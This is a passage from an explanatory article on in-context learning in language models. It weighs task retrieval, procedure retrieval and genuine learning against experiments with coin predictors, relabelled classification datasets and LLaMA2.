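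Falck and colleagues tested for this property in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data. It held over short continuations, but the models' forecasts drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

This counts against the exact Bayesian account but not against retrieval in general, because a model could select tasks by some cruder method and fail the test. A model can also pass without a list of tasks, as the coin predictor above does by estimating the bias from the tosses. Bayes' rule applies both to choosing from a short list and to estimating a quantity that could take any value.

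### Why dependence on pretraining doesn't prove retrieval

Riechers and colleagues show that a well-trained predictor's performance on any one pattern depends on every other pattern in its pretraining, because the predictor has to give the alternatives some weight until the context rules them out. So when models do better on what was common in their training text, as they often do, that isn't enough to show that they retrieve their answers.

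Their example uses predictors trained on different collections of biased coins and tested on a fair one. Suppose the first collection has three coins, which land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, and the second has 99, with biases from 1% to 99%. Before any tosses, both predictors correctly give heads a probability of 50%. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule moves the first predictor to 58% and the second to 66%. Both trained on a fair coin and saw the same toss, so the difference comes entirely from the other coins in their training. In the experiments, too, transformers' errors on the fair coin rose at first, then fell as more tosses showed that it was roughly fair.

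With three coins, the predictor is choosing from a list, but with a very large number of coins, it is in effect estimating a bias from the tosses. Both depend on pretraining, so we can't determine which one a model is doing by showing that its predictions depend on pretraining.

The rate of improvement may be more informative. With few coins, the remaining avoidable error eventually shrinks exponentially, while with very many, its average approaches 1/(2n) after n tosses, in natural units of information. That is about 0.005 after 100 tosses, and it halves each time the number of tosses doubles. This difference could distinguish selection from estimation in a controlled experiment. It would be harder to interpret in ordinary language, since the nested structure of text can also produce the slower improvement, as Riechers and colleagues note.

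Even a model that has acquired a true learning algorithm would depend on its pretraining. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that such a model can't be expected to learn tasks totally unrelated to those it trained on, because no method learns everything well. So Niu and colleagues' finding that models copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones doesn't invalidate the evidence that the models took the sequence from the prompt.

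### Three hypotheses tested against each other

*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* tries to refute the main explanations of in-context learning rather than support one of them. The first explanation is that the model selects a task it encountered in pretraining. The second, called meta-learning, is that pretraining gives the model a learning algorithm, which it applies to the examples.

To test task selection, the researchers replaced the labels in three classification datasets with nonsense, such as "por" for "positive" and "Ne" for "negative". This task almost certainly never occurred in pretraining, so a model that could only select known tasks should do no better than guessing. LLaMA2 70B was near chance with very few examples but scored above 80% with more, and on two of the datasets it eventually did as well as it had with ordinary labels. The researchers therefore rejected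 task selection.

To test the second explanation, meta-learning, they kept the ordinary labels and used a fixed function to alter the inputs, including template words such as "Review". They reasoned that a general learning algorithm should handle this about as well as altered labels. LLaMA2 stayed near or below chance however many examples they gave it. A logistic regression trained on token counts from the same examples scored about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing, so the examples did contain something to learn. The researchers rejected meta-learning as well, also finding in the separate test with random pairs of tokens that LLaMA2's successes and failures did not correlate with those of a linear model trained by gradient descent.

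The first rejection is convincing against strict task selection. The model had to learn from the prompt which nonsense word stood for which class. For the dataset with four classes, there are 24 possible assignments, so learning the right one takes 4.6 bits. However, the model could still have judged the reviews as usual and then looked up the new label, which is how Wang and colleagues explain success with unseen labels.

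The second rejection is weaker. Altering the inputs keeps a language model from using almost everything it knows about text, and a learning algorithm acquired from ordinary language might not work without that knowledge. Even the logistic regression beat guessing by only nine points. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which learning algorithm a model would have acquired, and they tested only LLaMA2 models.

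The researchers favour a third hypothesis, in which the model combines tasks it learned in pretraining into a new one. This brings back the original difficulty, because they show that a chain of synonyms can lead from "positive" to "tang". If familiar steps can be chained into almost any mapping, the hypothesis rules out very little. It does predict that natural pairings will be easier than random ones, and they were. On the 14-class dataset, LLaMA2 scored 95.8% when each class name was paired with a synonym and 59.8% with random tokens. But a model that learns from examples and has an initial bias toward familiar patterns would also do better with synonyms.

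### Observations that would count for and against each reading

The clearest comparison uses pairs of prompts that contain the same inputs and labels but match them according to different rules. The experimenter draws both rules at random after training and tests the model on new inputs. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from how each prompt matched inputs with labels.

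| Reading | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance retrieval | Accuracy collapses on newly written items of the same kind and difficulty | Accuracy is as high on new items as on old ones |
| Task retrieval | Both prompts get the same answers, and naming the task works as well as giving examples | Answers to new inputs follow whichever random rule the prompt used |
| Procedure retrieval | Adding or removing training text that practises a particular procedure changes success on fresh content that needs it | The model succeeds at rules that need a procedure known to be missing from its training |
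| Task learning | Answers to new inputs follow the rule, and accuracy rises as examples narrow it down | The model reproduces the pairs it was shown but can't extend the rule to new inputs |

To test procedure retrieval, researchers have to name the procedure before they see the results, because otherwise they could explain any success as retrieval of some procedure. They also need a model whose training text they can search and change.
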